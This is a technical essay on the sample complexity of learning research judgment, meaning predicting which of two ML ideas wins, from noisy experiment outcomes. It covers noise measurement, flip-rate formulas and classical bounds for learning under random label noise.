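# How many noisy experimental results it takes to learn better research judgment than an expert's

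## The question and what is needed to answer it

Research judgment is the ability to predict which of two ideas will do better before running an experiment. Scientists acquire it slowly, from their own experiments and other people's, and use it to decide which ideas are worth their time and equipment. In machine learning, where an experiment often ends in a single score, a computer can learn the same skill from records. Researchers give a model many past pairs of ideas with the winner marked in each, adjust it until it reproduces the marks, and test it on new pairs. Some of the marks are wrong because the same experiment run twice gives different scores, so the worse idea sometimes wins. We can roughly estimate how many of these unreliable results a learner needs to predict better than an expert. Most of the tools for doing so come from learning theory, the field that studies how the amount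 of data affects how well a learner can predict.

### Judgment as prediction

Suppose a team trains a small language model by a fixed recipe, and the finished model correctly answers 60 percent of the questions on a standard test. Two people propose changes to the recipe. Proposal A removes near-duplicate documents from the training text. Proposal B lengthens the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) rises from almost nothing to its working value. One colleague favours A because the model learns little from text it has already seen. Another favours B because large early adjustments can do lasting damage. Both arguments are plausible, so plausibility alone doesn't show which proposal is better. Over many such pairs, someone with research judgment will pick the better proposal more often than chance.

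Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for this task. Each example states a research goal as a set of tests, each with a numerical measure, describes two competing ideas, and labels the idea that won on more of the tests. They paired ideas only within a single paper because scores from different papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the ideas. For example, a comparison of LoRA and prompt tuning, two low-compute ways of adapting a model, means little if the method in one paper could adjust more parameters than the method in the other.

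Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) define the same task formally in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Given a goal g and two ideas h_A and h_B, the task is to predict y, which is 0 if h_A does better on g and 1 otherwise. They took their pairs from public leaderboards and kept each benchmark separate, whereas Wen and colleagues took a majority vote over several. The vote averages away some of the noise but makes the question vaguer, because an idea can win the vote and still lose on the one benchmark a team cares about.

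Most writers use "research taste" for something wider. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, and finds across more than 90,000 proposals that AI agents fall well short of human research communities. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the last two by giving AI models and human experts the same open-ended machine-learning problems while a fixed AI assistant did all the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), but models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest humans measured the spread between repeated runs in their first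 experiment and then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

So a model can be good at one part of taste and bad at another. It may predict winners well but still choose dull problems. Prediction is useful because, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a researcher who can foresee a result can skip that experiment and use the computing time where the outcome is uncertain.

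### Why the number matters

Taste is central to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. In its fastest scenarios, better taste alone, with no extra computing power and no better coding, makes each doubling of AI capability arrive sooner than the one before. A forum comment, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, argues that taste can improve a great deal. It defines taste as the skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment, and guesses that the very best researchers exceed those at the 90th percentile by perhaps a factor of ten, although their brains and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences between people affect their work that much, humans are probably not close to the limit of how good taste can get. This argument does not address how a machine would improve its taste.

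Ryan Greenblatt, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced in a 2026 interview as chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, responded to the comment by proposing that AIs be trained to predict the results of experiments. The predictions would then be used to choose which experiments to run and to skip those whose results are already near certain. It is very hard to train a person on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large, but Greenblatt argued that these results are "relatively clean" feedback for an AI. He thought that giving AIs very good taste this way might be somewhat tricky but not that hard, and he said he had no strong view on how much it would speed up progress overall.

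The arithmetic behind this is persuasive. A researcher who completes 200 experiments a year for 40 years will have seen 8,000 of them, and a model can train on that many records in a short time. It is also plausible that enough records could be produced. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas for training language models into code and tests them in large parallel batches. But the argument rests on an unsupported assumption that the results are "clean". If a fair share of them favor the worse option, 8,000 results carry only as much information as some smaller number of clean ones, and the size of the model's advantage depends on that number.

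A forum reply to the AI Futures model starts from much the same premise but is more cautious about what follows from it. It describes taste as a collection of rules of thumb for generating, refining and selecting experiments, learned from contact with the world, either directly or through textbooks and conversations with experts. The growth of taste therefore depends on throughput (how many experiments there are to learn from) and sample efficiency (how much the learner gets out of each). The reply adds that taste depreciates, because every discovery moves a field into slightly different conditions, where the old rules of thumb hold less well. Giving a model all the textbooks and expert interviews in existence would therefore produce a one-time boost that fades. The reply doesn't say how fast it would fade, and the rate surely varies between fields.

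To see how much the objection matters, suppose a laboratory adds 5,000 new comparisons a year and each comparison loses half its relevance every year. The stock is then equivalent to 5,000 fresh comparisons after one year, 7,500 after two and 8,750 after three, and it never exceeds 10,000. A learner that needs 8,000 fresh comparisons to overtake the expert will do so in the third year, but one that needs 20,000 never will unless experiments become faster or the learner can be made to need fewer comparisons.

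Greenblatt is right that a machine's clearest advantage over a person is the number of results it can learn from, but the reply is also right that a total means little without knowing how quickly results arrive and how long they stay useful. Which consideration matters more in a given field depends on how many results it takes to learn better judgment than an expert's.

### The vocabulary of learning theory

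A training example is a pair of ideas with its goal and its recorded winner, which is called the label or outcome label. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a predictor calls correctly. Wen and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on 6,000 examples and measured an accuracy of 77 percent on 1,585 others. They asked about every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent under that rule instead of 50, which matters when comparing their figures with anyone else's. Some recorded labels are wrong, so agreement with the labels differs from agreement with the truth, meaning the order that unlimited repetition of both experiments would reveal. Unless stated otherwise, accuracy means agreement with the truth.

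Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. It depends on the hypothesis class, the set of prediction rules among which the learner chooses. Take the simplest case, in which the class holds N rules, one of them is always right, and every label is correct. The learner discards any rule that miscalls an example. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of all pairs survives one example with probability below 1 − ε, and survives n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is itself less than e^(−εn). With N rules in the class, the chance that any such bad rule survives is below N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small tolerated risk δ gives

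n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With clean data, n is about 170 for a million rules, a 10 percent error rate and a 5 percent risk. Squaring the number of rules, to a trillion, raises n only to about 306.

The procedure fails when labels are noisy, because even the perfect rule will disagree with the wrong labels, and a learner that discards rules at the first disagreement will discard it too. The learner has to count each rule's disagreements instead, and it needs more examples before the better rules have clearly fewer than the others.

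Real learners usually adjust numbers rather than pick from a list. A simple one might describe each proposal by 20 attributes (such as whether it alters the data, adds parameters, or has worked on a smaller model), attach a weight to each attribute, and predict that the proposal with the higher total will win. Its effective complexity, written d, is roughly 20, the number of weights it must estimate. If the labels are clean and the class contains a perfect rule, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of d/ε examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a 5 percent error rate, that comes to 400 examples when d = 20 and 20,000 when d = 1,000.

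A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but it does not have to learn billions of things from the outcomes. It has already learned from a great many papers, in some form, that duplicated text is wasteful and that unstable training is bad. Its effective complexity is what it still has to learn from the outcomes. Estimating this requires measuring how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, because inspecting the model does not reveal it.

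A predictor's prior is what it believes before it sees the new outcomes. The language model gets its prior from what it has read, and an expert gets one from years of practice. The expert prior is the set of predictions the expert makes before seeing the new outcomes. A good prior reduces the number of examples a learner needs. If the learner with 20 weights already knows 15 of them, it has only five left to estimate and needs about 100 examples instead of the 400. With a bad prior, the learner needs extra outcomes to correct it.

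### The running example

The calculations use one invented case. A laboratory tests many small changes to a training recipe. Each change has a true effect, which is the average shift in the score over unlimited repetitions, and these effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ across all the changes. Scores from repeated runs of the same change, identical except for the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data), also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The laboratory runs each change once and, for each pair, labels the change with the higher score as better. In this case σ = τ, so chance moves a score about as much as a typical change does.

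Suppose τ and σ are both half a percentage point. Proposal A's true effect is to add 0.4 points to the baseline of 60, and proposal B's is to subtract 0.1, so A is better by half a point. But noise lowers A's measured score to 60.1 and raises B's to 60.3, so the laboratory records B as the winner. This label is wrong, even though nobody made a mistake and nothing in the record reveals the error. When σ = τ, about one label in four is wrong in this way.

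Close pairs are the main difficulty. Mule and colleagues sorted their 11,488 pairs by the gap between the two scores, measured in standard deviations across all entries on the same leaderboard. This unit is roughly comparable to τ, although leaderboard scores also contain noise. The gap was about one unit for 6,614 pairs, about two for 3,745 and about three for 1,129. Their hardest tier starts at 0.8 units, so the dataset leaves out the closest pairs. In the running example, about 43 percent of all pairs have a true gap smaller than 0.8τ, and the laboratory keeps them all.

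The running example assumes σ = τ because this keeps the arithmetic simple and lies within a believable range. Jaffe and Sherburn provide one check on whether it is realistic. They re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds and calculated how far a perfect forecaster, who knew each experiment's true average, would typically miss the score of a single run. The miss was 0.211, in units of the usual change between one score and the next, compared with 0.608 for a forecaster who guessed that the next score would equal the last one. The ratio is about 0.35. It would be 0.5 for unrelated changes with σ = τ, so the running example is somewhat noisier than their tasks. However, they chose tasks with low-noise scoring, and their figure leaves out the variation from a programmer implementing the same idea in slightly different ways. A laboratory that wants its own answer would need to measure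 this ratio itself.

### The order of work

The estimate goes through seven steps, each of which uses the results of those before it.

1. Measure the noise, by repeating some experiments and working out how often a single comparison names the wrong winner.
2. Identify its kind. Errors that hit every label with the same probability cost the learner something different from errors that fall mainly on real improvements or on one type of idea.
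3. Convert the noise into a number of outcomes, using the sample complexity for clean labels as the starting point.
4. Measure the expert on the same pairs and the same scale as the learner.
5. Compute the crossover point, the number of outcomes at which the learner's accuracy passes the expert's.
6. Allocate the runs between repeating old comparisons, which gives fewer and cleaner labels, and trying new ones.
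7. Compare the result with the amounts of data that trained systems have needed in practice.

The method estimates the required number of outcomes only to within an order of magnitude. A laboratory can use it to learn whether it needs thousands of comparisons or hundreds of thousands, but not whether it needs 4,000 or 6,000. A few dozen repeated runs are enough to estimate the noise fairly well, and a few hundred predictions give the expert's accuracy to within several percentage points. Effective complexity is much harder to estimate. Two reasonable people could put it at 50 and at 1,000 for the same model and the same kind of experiment, and the required number of outcomes is proportional to it.

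## Measuring how often an experiment gives the wrong answer

A laboratory can work out what share of its labels are wrong, without knowing which ones, by repeating some experiments and comparing how much the scores change between runs with the usual difference between proposals. If scores change by a tenth of a point between runs while proposals differ by two points, nearly every label is right, but if scores change by two points while proposals differ by a tenth, the labels are little better than chance.

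### Where the errors come from

The most familiar source of noise is the training seed. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a language model trained on its own answers. Training on the answer it gave most often, or majority voting, changed its accuracy by +4.0 points with one seed, −2.8 with another and −1.0 with a third. The effect still changed sign between seeds when the researchers scored all three on the same 175 problems. A rival method, STaR, gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points with every seed. The label "STaR beats majority voting" would therefore have been the same with any of the three seeds, but the label "majority voting helps" would have depended on which seed was run.

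A test also has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 4 points, and two such models must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5 percent significance test. Comparing the models question by question lowers the required difference to 8 points, because they tend to miss the same questions. Also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in Wang's comparisons.

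Repeated runs on the same questions don't reveal data noise. A laboratory that cares only about its own test can ignore it, but one that wants to know which recipe is better in general has to add it to σ. Wang's rule of thumb is that on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of a single model's score. In the running example, models score about 60 percent and the noise in a difference is √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points. The rule implies that a test would need about 4,800 questions to get the noise that low, even if training were perfectly repeatable, and many tests are much smaller.

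A model's score also depends on which checkpoint, or copy saved during training, the team chooses to test. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters and found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. They also trained ten models that differed only in the random numbers they started from and ten that differed only in data order. The tests whose scores varied most across late checkpoints were mostly the ones whose scores varied most across these repeated runs (R² of 0.82 for starting numbers and 0.86 for data order). Teams can therefore use checkpoints to find out which tests are noisy without training more models. Checkpoints can't replace repeated runs, because the two kinds of noise can be highly correlated but differ in size, and because all the checkpoints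 of a run share the same starting numbers and data order.

People also make mistakes in recording results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several language models to reason in Greek and had another model judge their grammar. A bug in their code put a stray marker in front of one model's correct answers, and the judge failed them for it. Once they fixed the bug, an apparent loss in grammar became a gain. Repeating the training would not have exposed this mistake, because the same code would have processed the new answers. Checking a sample of labels by hand can catch such mistakes. If clerical errors flip 2 percent of labels, independently of the noise, a flip rate of 25 percent rises to 26 percent. Datasets compiled from published papers can have many more clerical errors.

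### Estimating σ from repeated runs

To estimate σ, the laboratory picks k changes at random and runs each one m times. For each change, it subtracts the average score from each of its scores and squares the differences. It then adds up the squares from all k changes, divides by k(m − 1), and takes the square root.

Using many changes matters more than repeating any one of them many times. The standard deviation from three runs of a single experiment is a very imprecise estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Repeating each of 20 changes three times, for 60 runs in total, would narrow the interval to between 0.82 and 1.28 times the estimate. This assumes that all changes are about equally noisy, which is worth checking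 before pooling them.

Each repetition should also start from the earliest step that involves chance. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proves that the variances of nested sources of randomness add if the sources are independent, so noise can only grow as more of the process varies. A laboratory that rescores a finished model without retraining it therefore gets only a lower bound on σ.

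With σ in hand, it is easy to say when a difference between two single runs is informative. Each score has variance σ², so the difference has variance 2σ². If two changes are equally good, their scores will differ by less than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

in 95 percent of comparisons. In the running example this threshold is 1.39 points, and only about one pair in six exceeds it. The multiplier must be larger when σ is itself a rough estimate. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, estimated each standard deviation from five runs and therefore used 3.93 instead of 2.77. Averaging three runs on each side would lower it to about 2.3 by Chanin's formula. (The paper prints 1.6, which would be right only if one knew σ exactly.)

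The threshold is useful for deciding whether to adopt a single proposal, but smaller differences still contain information. If the laboratory in the running example sees a gap of exactly 1.39 points, the higher-scoring change has a 92 percent probability of being better, given how true effects are distributed there. For a gap of 0.2 points, like the one by which B wrongly beat A, the probability is 58 percent. A learner can use such weak evidence if there is enough of it, so it makes no sense to discard five-sixths of the data. The important quantity for the learner is the average rate of wrong labels.

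All of this assumes that noise follows a bell curve, which is not always true. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a recipe for fine-tuning a small language model to detect false answers. Most runs score about 0.97, but roughly one in five fails, and several of those score near chance level, so hardly any run scores close to the average. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the low run they saw may be a failure of this kind. Such failures can make the worse recipe win most single-run comparisons. Suppose a recipe scores 97 in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth, for an average of 87.6, while a rival always scores 90. The rival is better on average but loses 80 percent of the comparisons. A laboratory with such recipes should count failed runs separately and decide whether it cares about the average or about the typical successful run.

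### From σ to the flip rate

The chance that a pair gets the wrong label depends on the true gap between its two changes. In the running example, this chance is 44 percent for a gap of 0.1 points, 24 percent for half a point (the gap between A and B) and 8 percent for a full point. The flip rate η is the average of this chance over all the pairs the laboratory compares.

There is a neat way to find this average. The true gap between two randomly chosen changes follows a bell curve with standard deviation √2τ, and the noise in the measured gap follows one with standard deviation √2σ. Plot each pair as a point, with the true gap on the horizontal axis and the noise on the vertical axis, and divide each by its own standard deviation. The cloud of points is then perfectly round, so a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. A label is wrong when the noise has the opposite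 sign to the true gap and is larger. These points fill two opposite wedges next to the vertical axis, each with an angle of arctan(σ/τ). Their share of the full circle is

η = 2 arctan(σ/τ) / 2π = arctan(σ/τ) / π.

When σ = τ, the angle is 45 degrees out of 180, so 25 percent of labels are wrong. Halving the noise lowers the flip rate to 15 percent, and doubling it raises the rate to 35 percent. The rate depends only on the ratio of σ to τ, so a laboratory with very repeatable experiments can still get many wrong labels if its proposals hardly differ from one another.

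The remaining quantity, τ, is smaller than the standard deviation of single-run scores across many changes, because those scores include noise. The variance of the scores is τ² + σ², so the laboratory must subtract σ² to get τ². In the running example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 points, while τ is 0.5. Someone who used 0.71 for τ would conclude that 20 percent of labels are wrong, when 25 percent are.

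The subtraction also makes the estimate less precise, because an error in σ² produces the opposite error in τ². Even if the laboratory knows the overall spread of scores exactly, 60 repeated runs narrow the running example's flip rate only to between about 20 and 36 percent. With 216 runs, the number Jaffe and Sherburn used to measure their noise, the range narrows to between 22 and 29 percent. Their figures imply a flip rate of about 16 percent, assuming successive experiments are unrelated.

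### Estimating the flip rate from agreement

Sometimes the records contain only winners, with no scores. The laboratory can then repeat whole comparisons, running both changes again with new seeds, and count how often the same change wins. Call this share A. If every label has the same chance η of being wrong, two repetitions agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = (1 − η)² + η²,

which gives

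η = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Unfortunately, labels are more likely to be wrong for near-ties than for pairs with a wide gap, which almost always come out right. In the running example, the measured gaps in two repetitions have a correlation of one half, so A = 2/3. The formula then gives a flip rate of 21 percent, but the true rate is 25 percent.

The estimate is always a lower bound on the average flip rate, η. Let ηᵢ be the flip rate of pair i. Then 2A − 1 is the average of (1 − 2ηᵢ)² over all pairs, and its square root is at least as large as the average of 1 − 2ηᵢ, which is the correct value for the formula. The two are equal only when every pair has the same flip rate. If the better change wins at least half the time in every pair, η also cannot exceed 1 − A, and it reaches that value when every pair has a flip rate of either zero or one half. Under that condition, an agreement of two-thirds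 is compatible with any average flip rate from 21 to 33 percent.

| σ/τ | True flip rate | Agreement between two repetitions | Flip rate by the agreement formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 89% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| 1 | 25% | 67% | 21% |
| 2 | 35% | 56% | 32% |

If effects and noise both follow bell curves, the bias is easy to remove. When the two repetitions agree on the winner in a fraction A of comparisons, the correlation between their measured gaps is ρ = cos(π(1 − A)), and the flip rate is η = arccos(√ρ)/π. For A = 2/3, this gives ρ = 0.5 and η = 25 percent. But counting winners discards the size of each gap, so the method needs a lot of data. In this example, repeating 200 comparisons, which takes 800 runs, would place the flip rate between about 20 and 31 percent. A laboratory that has the scores is better off using them. Agreement also misses any mistake that affects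 both repetitions in the same way, such as a bug in the grading code.

### How noisy real experiments are

Researchers often report only the error that comes from the finite test set, which can be smaller than the error from training noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the test-set error at ±3.4 points for their 1,000 questions and found that changing only the seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points. They concluded that training noise was roughly twice as large, but this compares the range of three runs with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, the test-set standard deviation is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large, and even the low end of their interval for it, 2.3, is above 1.7. Training noise was therefore probably the larger source of error, though three runs are too few to show by how much. It was large enough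 to invalidate five conclusions they had already written down.

This result doesn't hold for every test. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The number of pairs with significantly different scores was higher than sampling error alone would produce on NQ, a question-answering test, and lower on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a passage. A laboratory therefore can't infer seed noise from the number of questions in a test.

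Chanin measured evaluation noise and training noise in separate experiments on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. The experiments used SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for these autoencoders. Chanin first scored one finished autoencoder five times with different seeds. Scores on the best tests barely varied. One probing score averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so two autoencoders need to differ by only 0.008 for the difference to be reliable. Another score, which measures how well the autoencoder keeps related concepts apart, averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Its smallest reliable difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score.

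Chanin then trained four versions of an autoencoder that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. One probing score had changed by just 0.001 when Chanin repeated the evaluation, but the version accounted for only 15 percent of its variance in this experiment, and the seed and checkpoint accounted for the rest. On nine scores, each seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would do this on about 13 of the 34, so the count illustrates the problem but isn't evidence for it. The evidence is the small share of variance due to the version. The four versions were also very similar, as competing ideas in a laboratory often are.

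A flip rate can be estimated from this share of variance. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) compares training recipes over five seeds and reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in measured effects that persists from seed to seed, or τ²/(τ² + σ²). It was 0.80 for changes to what the training data contained, 0.52 for changes to the order of the data and 0.20 for changes to its arrangement. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, these values correspond to flip rates of about 15, 24 and 35 percent. The rate for arrangement could be as high as 50 percent, because the persistent part of its variance was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The running example would have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, close to the result for data order.

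The same laboratory can therefore have good labels for one kind of idea and bad ones for another. The ratio can also vary within a single kind. *The Free-Recipe Limit* reports that, with the volume of data matched, the reliability of one effect of data order fell from 0.86 to 0.15 as the training budget changed. A flip rate measured on short runs may be badly wrong for longer ones.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced the largest set of repeated training runs for *DataDecide*, training 1,050 language models with 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes and three seeds. At the largest size, about a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some collections on most tests. For those collections, a difference between two single runs on one test is informative only above about 5.5 points. They also compared this noise with the spread (the standard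 deviation of the collections' average scores), which is close to τ. Some tests predicted winners well because their noise was low, and others because the collections scored very differently on them. They also used small models to predict which collection would win at a larger size. Those predictions contain non-random error that repeating the runs can't remove, because one collection can overtake another as models grow.

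Heineman and colleagues used the same models to check whether the ratio of signal to noise explains why some tests lead to better decisions. They defined signal as the largest gap between any two models and noise as the standard deviation across a model's last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often small models picked the right collection, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79 (R² = 0.63). This is the pattern to expect from the arctan formula, in which the flip rate depends only on the ratio.

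Their ratio differs from τ/σ because the largest gap among 25 models is typically about four standard deviations. After correction for this and for noise in the scores, their figures for billion-parameter models imply a flip rate of about 11 percent on HellaSwag and 20 percent on ARC Challenge. Both rates are probably too low, because checkpoints leave out some of the noise from the seed. Individual questions can be much less stable than the total score. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) found in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that questions from these two tests varied more between seeds than most other questions did.

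A laboratory can sometimes reduce its flip rate without repeating any training. Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual pass-or-fail scores with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio of signal to noise rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and the share of decisions based on small models that were correct rose from 68 to 95 percent. The finer measure helped because the small models solved too few problems for pass-or-fail scores to distinguish them. Such a measure is worth trying before paying for more runs, provided that it ranks ideas in the same order as the score the laboratory cares about.

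## Errors that strike all labels equally

A laboratory that knows its flip rate can calculate how many extra outcomes it needs to make up for wrong labels. The calculation is simplest when every label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of which ideas are being compared and which is really better. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model, now called random classification noise. A random process draws an example with its correct label, then flips the label with probability η, independently of everything else. The paper's example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from luggage searches that occasionally miss a stash or catch an innocent traveler.

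The flip rate has to be below one half. At one half the labels are random, and above it the learner would do better to reverse them all. Real outcome labels don't quite fit this model, because close pairs get wrong labels more often than wide ones, but the model shows the effect of noise most clearly.

### Why the best rule still looks best

Suppose a rule miscalls a fraction R of all pairs. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability R(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − R)η. When both are wrong they agree, since there are only two possible answers. The rule's total rate of disagreement is therefore

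R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + R(1 − 2η).

With a flip rate of 25 percent, a perfect rule disagrees with 25 percent of the labels, a rule that errs on 10 percent of pairs disagrees with 30 percent, and one that errs on 20 percent disagrees with 35 percent. The rules rank in the same order as with clean labels, but the gaps are half as wide. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that this holds even if the class of rules being considered contains no perfect rule. This matters for research judgment because probably no rule can predict the winner of every pair from the proposals alone.

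The learner therefore doesn't have to find out which labels are wrong. It can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, just as it would if it trusted them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property immunity. They also tried ignoring the noise on CIFAR-N, a collection of pictures that people had sometimes mislabeled. They fitted a simple linear classifier to features from a model trained on pictures without labels, and got the best results on that benchmark at the time.

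Learners can tolerate this much error only because it is random. Diochnos presents Kearns and Li's proof that if an adversary can replace a fraction η of the examples, both descriptions and labels, no amount of data guarantees an error rate below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error rate of 10 percent, that limit is about 9 percent. When labels are flipped at random, enough data can overcome any flip rate below 50 percent.

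### The Angluin-Laird bound

To find out how much data is enough, suppose the class contains a perfect rule, and call a rule bad if its true error is ε or more. The perfect rule's expected rate of disagreement with the outcomes is η, and every bad rule's is at least η + ε(1 − 2η). But the learner sees only m outcomes, and by luck a bad rule may disagree with fewer of them than the perfect rule does. This can't happen if every rule's observed rate is within half the gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2, of its expected rate.

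Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that one rule's observed rate is off by ξ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mξ²). Substituting half the gap for ξ gives 2e^(−mε²(1−2η)²/2). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that any of them is off by this much is at most |H| times as large. Setting that chance equal to the tolerated risk δ and solving for m gives the bound that Angluin and Laird proved, in the slightly tidier form that Diochnos uses:

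m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For a class of 2²⁰ rules (about a million), a target error rate of 10 percent and a risk of 5 percent, the logarithm is 17.55, so the bound is about 3,500 outcomes without noise. With a flip rate of 25 percent, 1 − 2η is one half and its square is one quarter, so the bound rises to about 14,000. Squaring the number of rules would raise that 14,000 to only about 25,000, while halving the target error rate would raise it to about 56,000.

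A class with adjustable weights contains infinitely many rules, so |H| can't be used. The usual replacement for its logarithm is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. This dimension is the formal counterpart of effective complexity, d, and equals 20 for a weighted sum of 20 attributes.

### Sharper bounds

The figure of 3,500 for clean labels looks too high, because discarding every rule that miscalls an example takes only about 170 clean outcomes for the same class, error rate and risk. The gap arises because the proof behind the larger figure estimates each rule's disagreement rate separately, while the learner only has to find out which rule is better. A bad rule gives the same answer as the perfect one on most pairs, and a wrong label on one of those pairs counts equally against both, so it doesn't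 affect the comparison.

Only the disputed pairs matter, and these are the pairs that the bad rule gets wrong. Each of their labels supports the perfect rule with probability 1 − η, so the bad rule can tie or win only if at least half of them are wrong. With k disputed pairs, the probability of this is at most (2√(η(1 − η)))ᵏ. Averaging over the number of disputed pairs among m outcomes, and adding up the risk from all the bad rules, gives

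m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

Without noise, this formula reduces to the one for clean labels and again gives 170 results. With a flip rate of 25 percent, it gives about 1,260, less than a tenth of the earlier 14,000. The number of results needed now grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the target error rate only doubles it.

Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had found a bound of this kind by 1987. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalizes the bound to infinite classes. If the flip rate is Δ below one half, d/(εΔ²) outcomes are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms.

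No learner can do much better in the worst case. Simon's *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts* proves a lower bound of order d/(εγ²) for rules that give each answer a probability. Noisy labels are a special case in which the probabilities are η and 1 − η. Both are (1 − 2η)/2 from one half, and setting γ to this distance gives a bound of order d/(ε(1 − 2η)²). Aslam and Decatur showed in 1996 that even a learner choosing between just two rules needs a number of outcomes of order ln(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²) to be confident of its choice.

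*Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) raised the lower bound by a factor of log(1/ε) for many natural classes, including weighted sums, provided that the flip rate isn't close to zero. It also showed that Laird's analysis gives an upper bound that matches this lower bound up to a constant factor if the learner knows how the examples are distributed.

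But all these results assume that some rule in the class is perfect. If even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to find a rule whose error is within ε of the best one's, which is harder. A worse rule will be right on some of the disputed pairs, so even clean labels give mixed evidence. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derived lower bounds for both cases, and when no rule is perfect, the number of outcomes needed grows as 1/ε². Zhu and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds in a general setting that includes this one. With symmetric noise, the excess error shrinks in proportion to √(d/m)/(1 − 2η), so the learner needs about d/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) outcomes.

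Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning 20 weights with a flip rate of 25 percent and ε = 0.05 takes about 1,600 outcomes if a perfect rule exists and 32,000 if not. The gap is smaller when the best rule is nearly perfect. For research judgment, the higher figure is probably safer to plan with, because two short proposals rarely contain everything that decides which will win.

The bounds also assume that the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. A computer can check a million rules one by one, but not every setting of 1,000 weights. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-hard even for rules that only require certain yes-or-no attributes to all be present, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster methods can sometimes avoid the search, but they may need more data. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification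 Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) studies weighted sums that keep the two answers apart by some minimum margin. The data needed in principle grow as 1/ε, but the data needed by the paper's fast algorithm grow as 1/ε², and the paper proves that a broad family of efficient methods can't improve on that growth rate.

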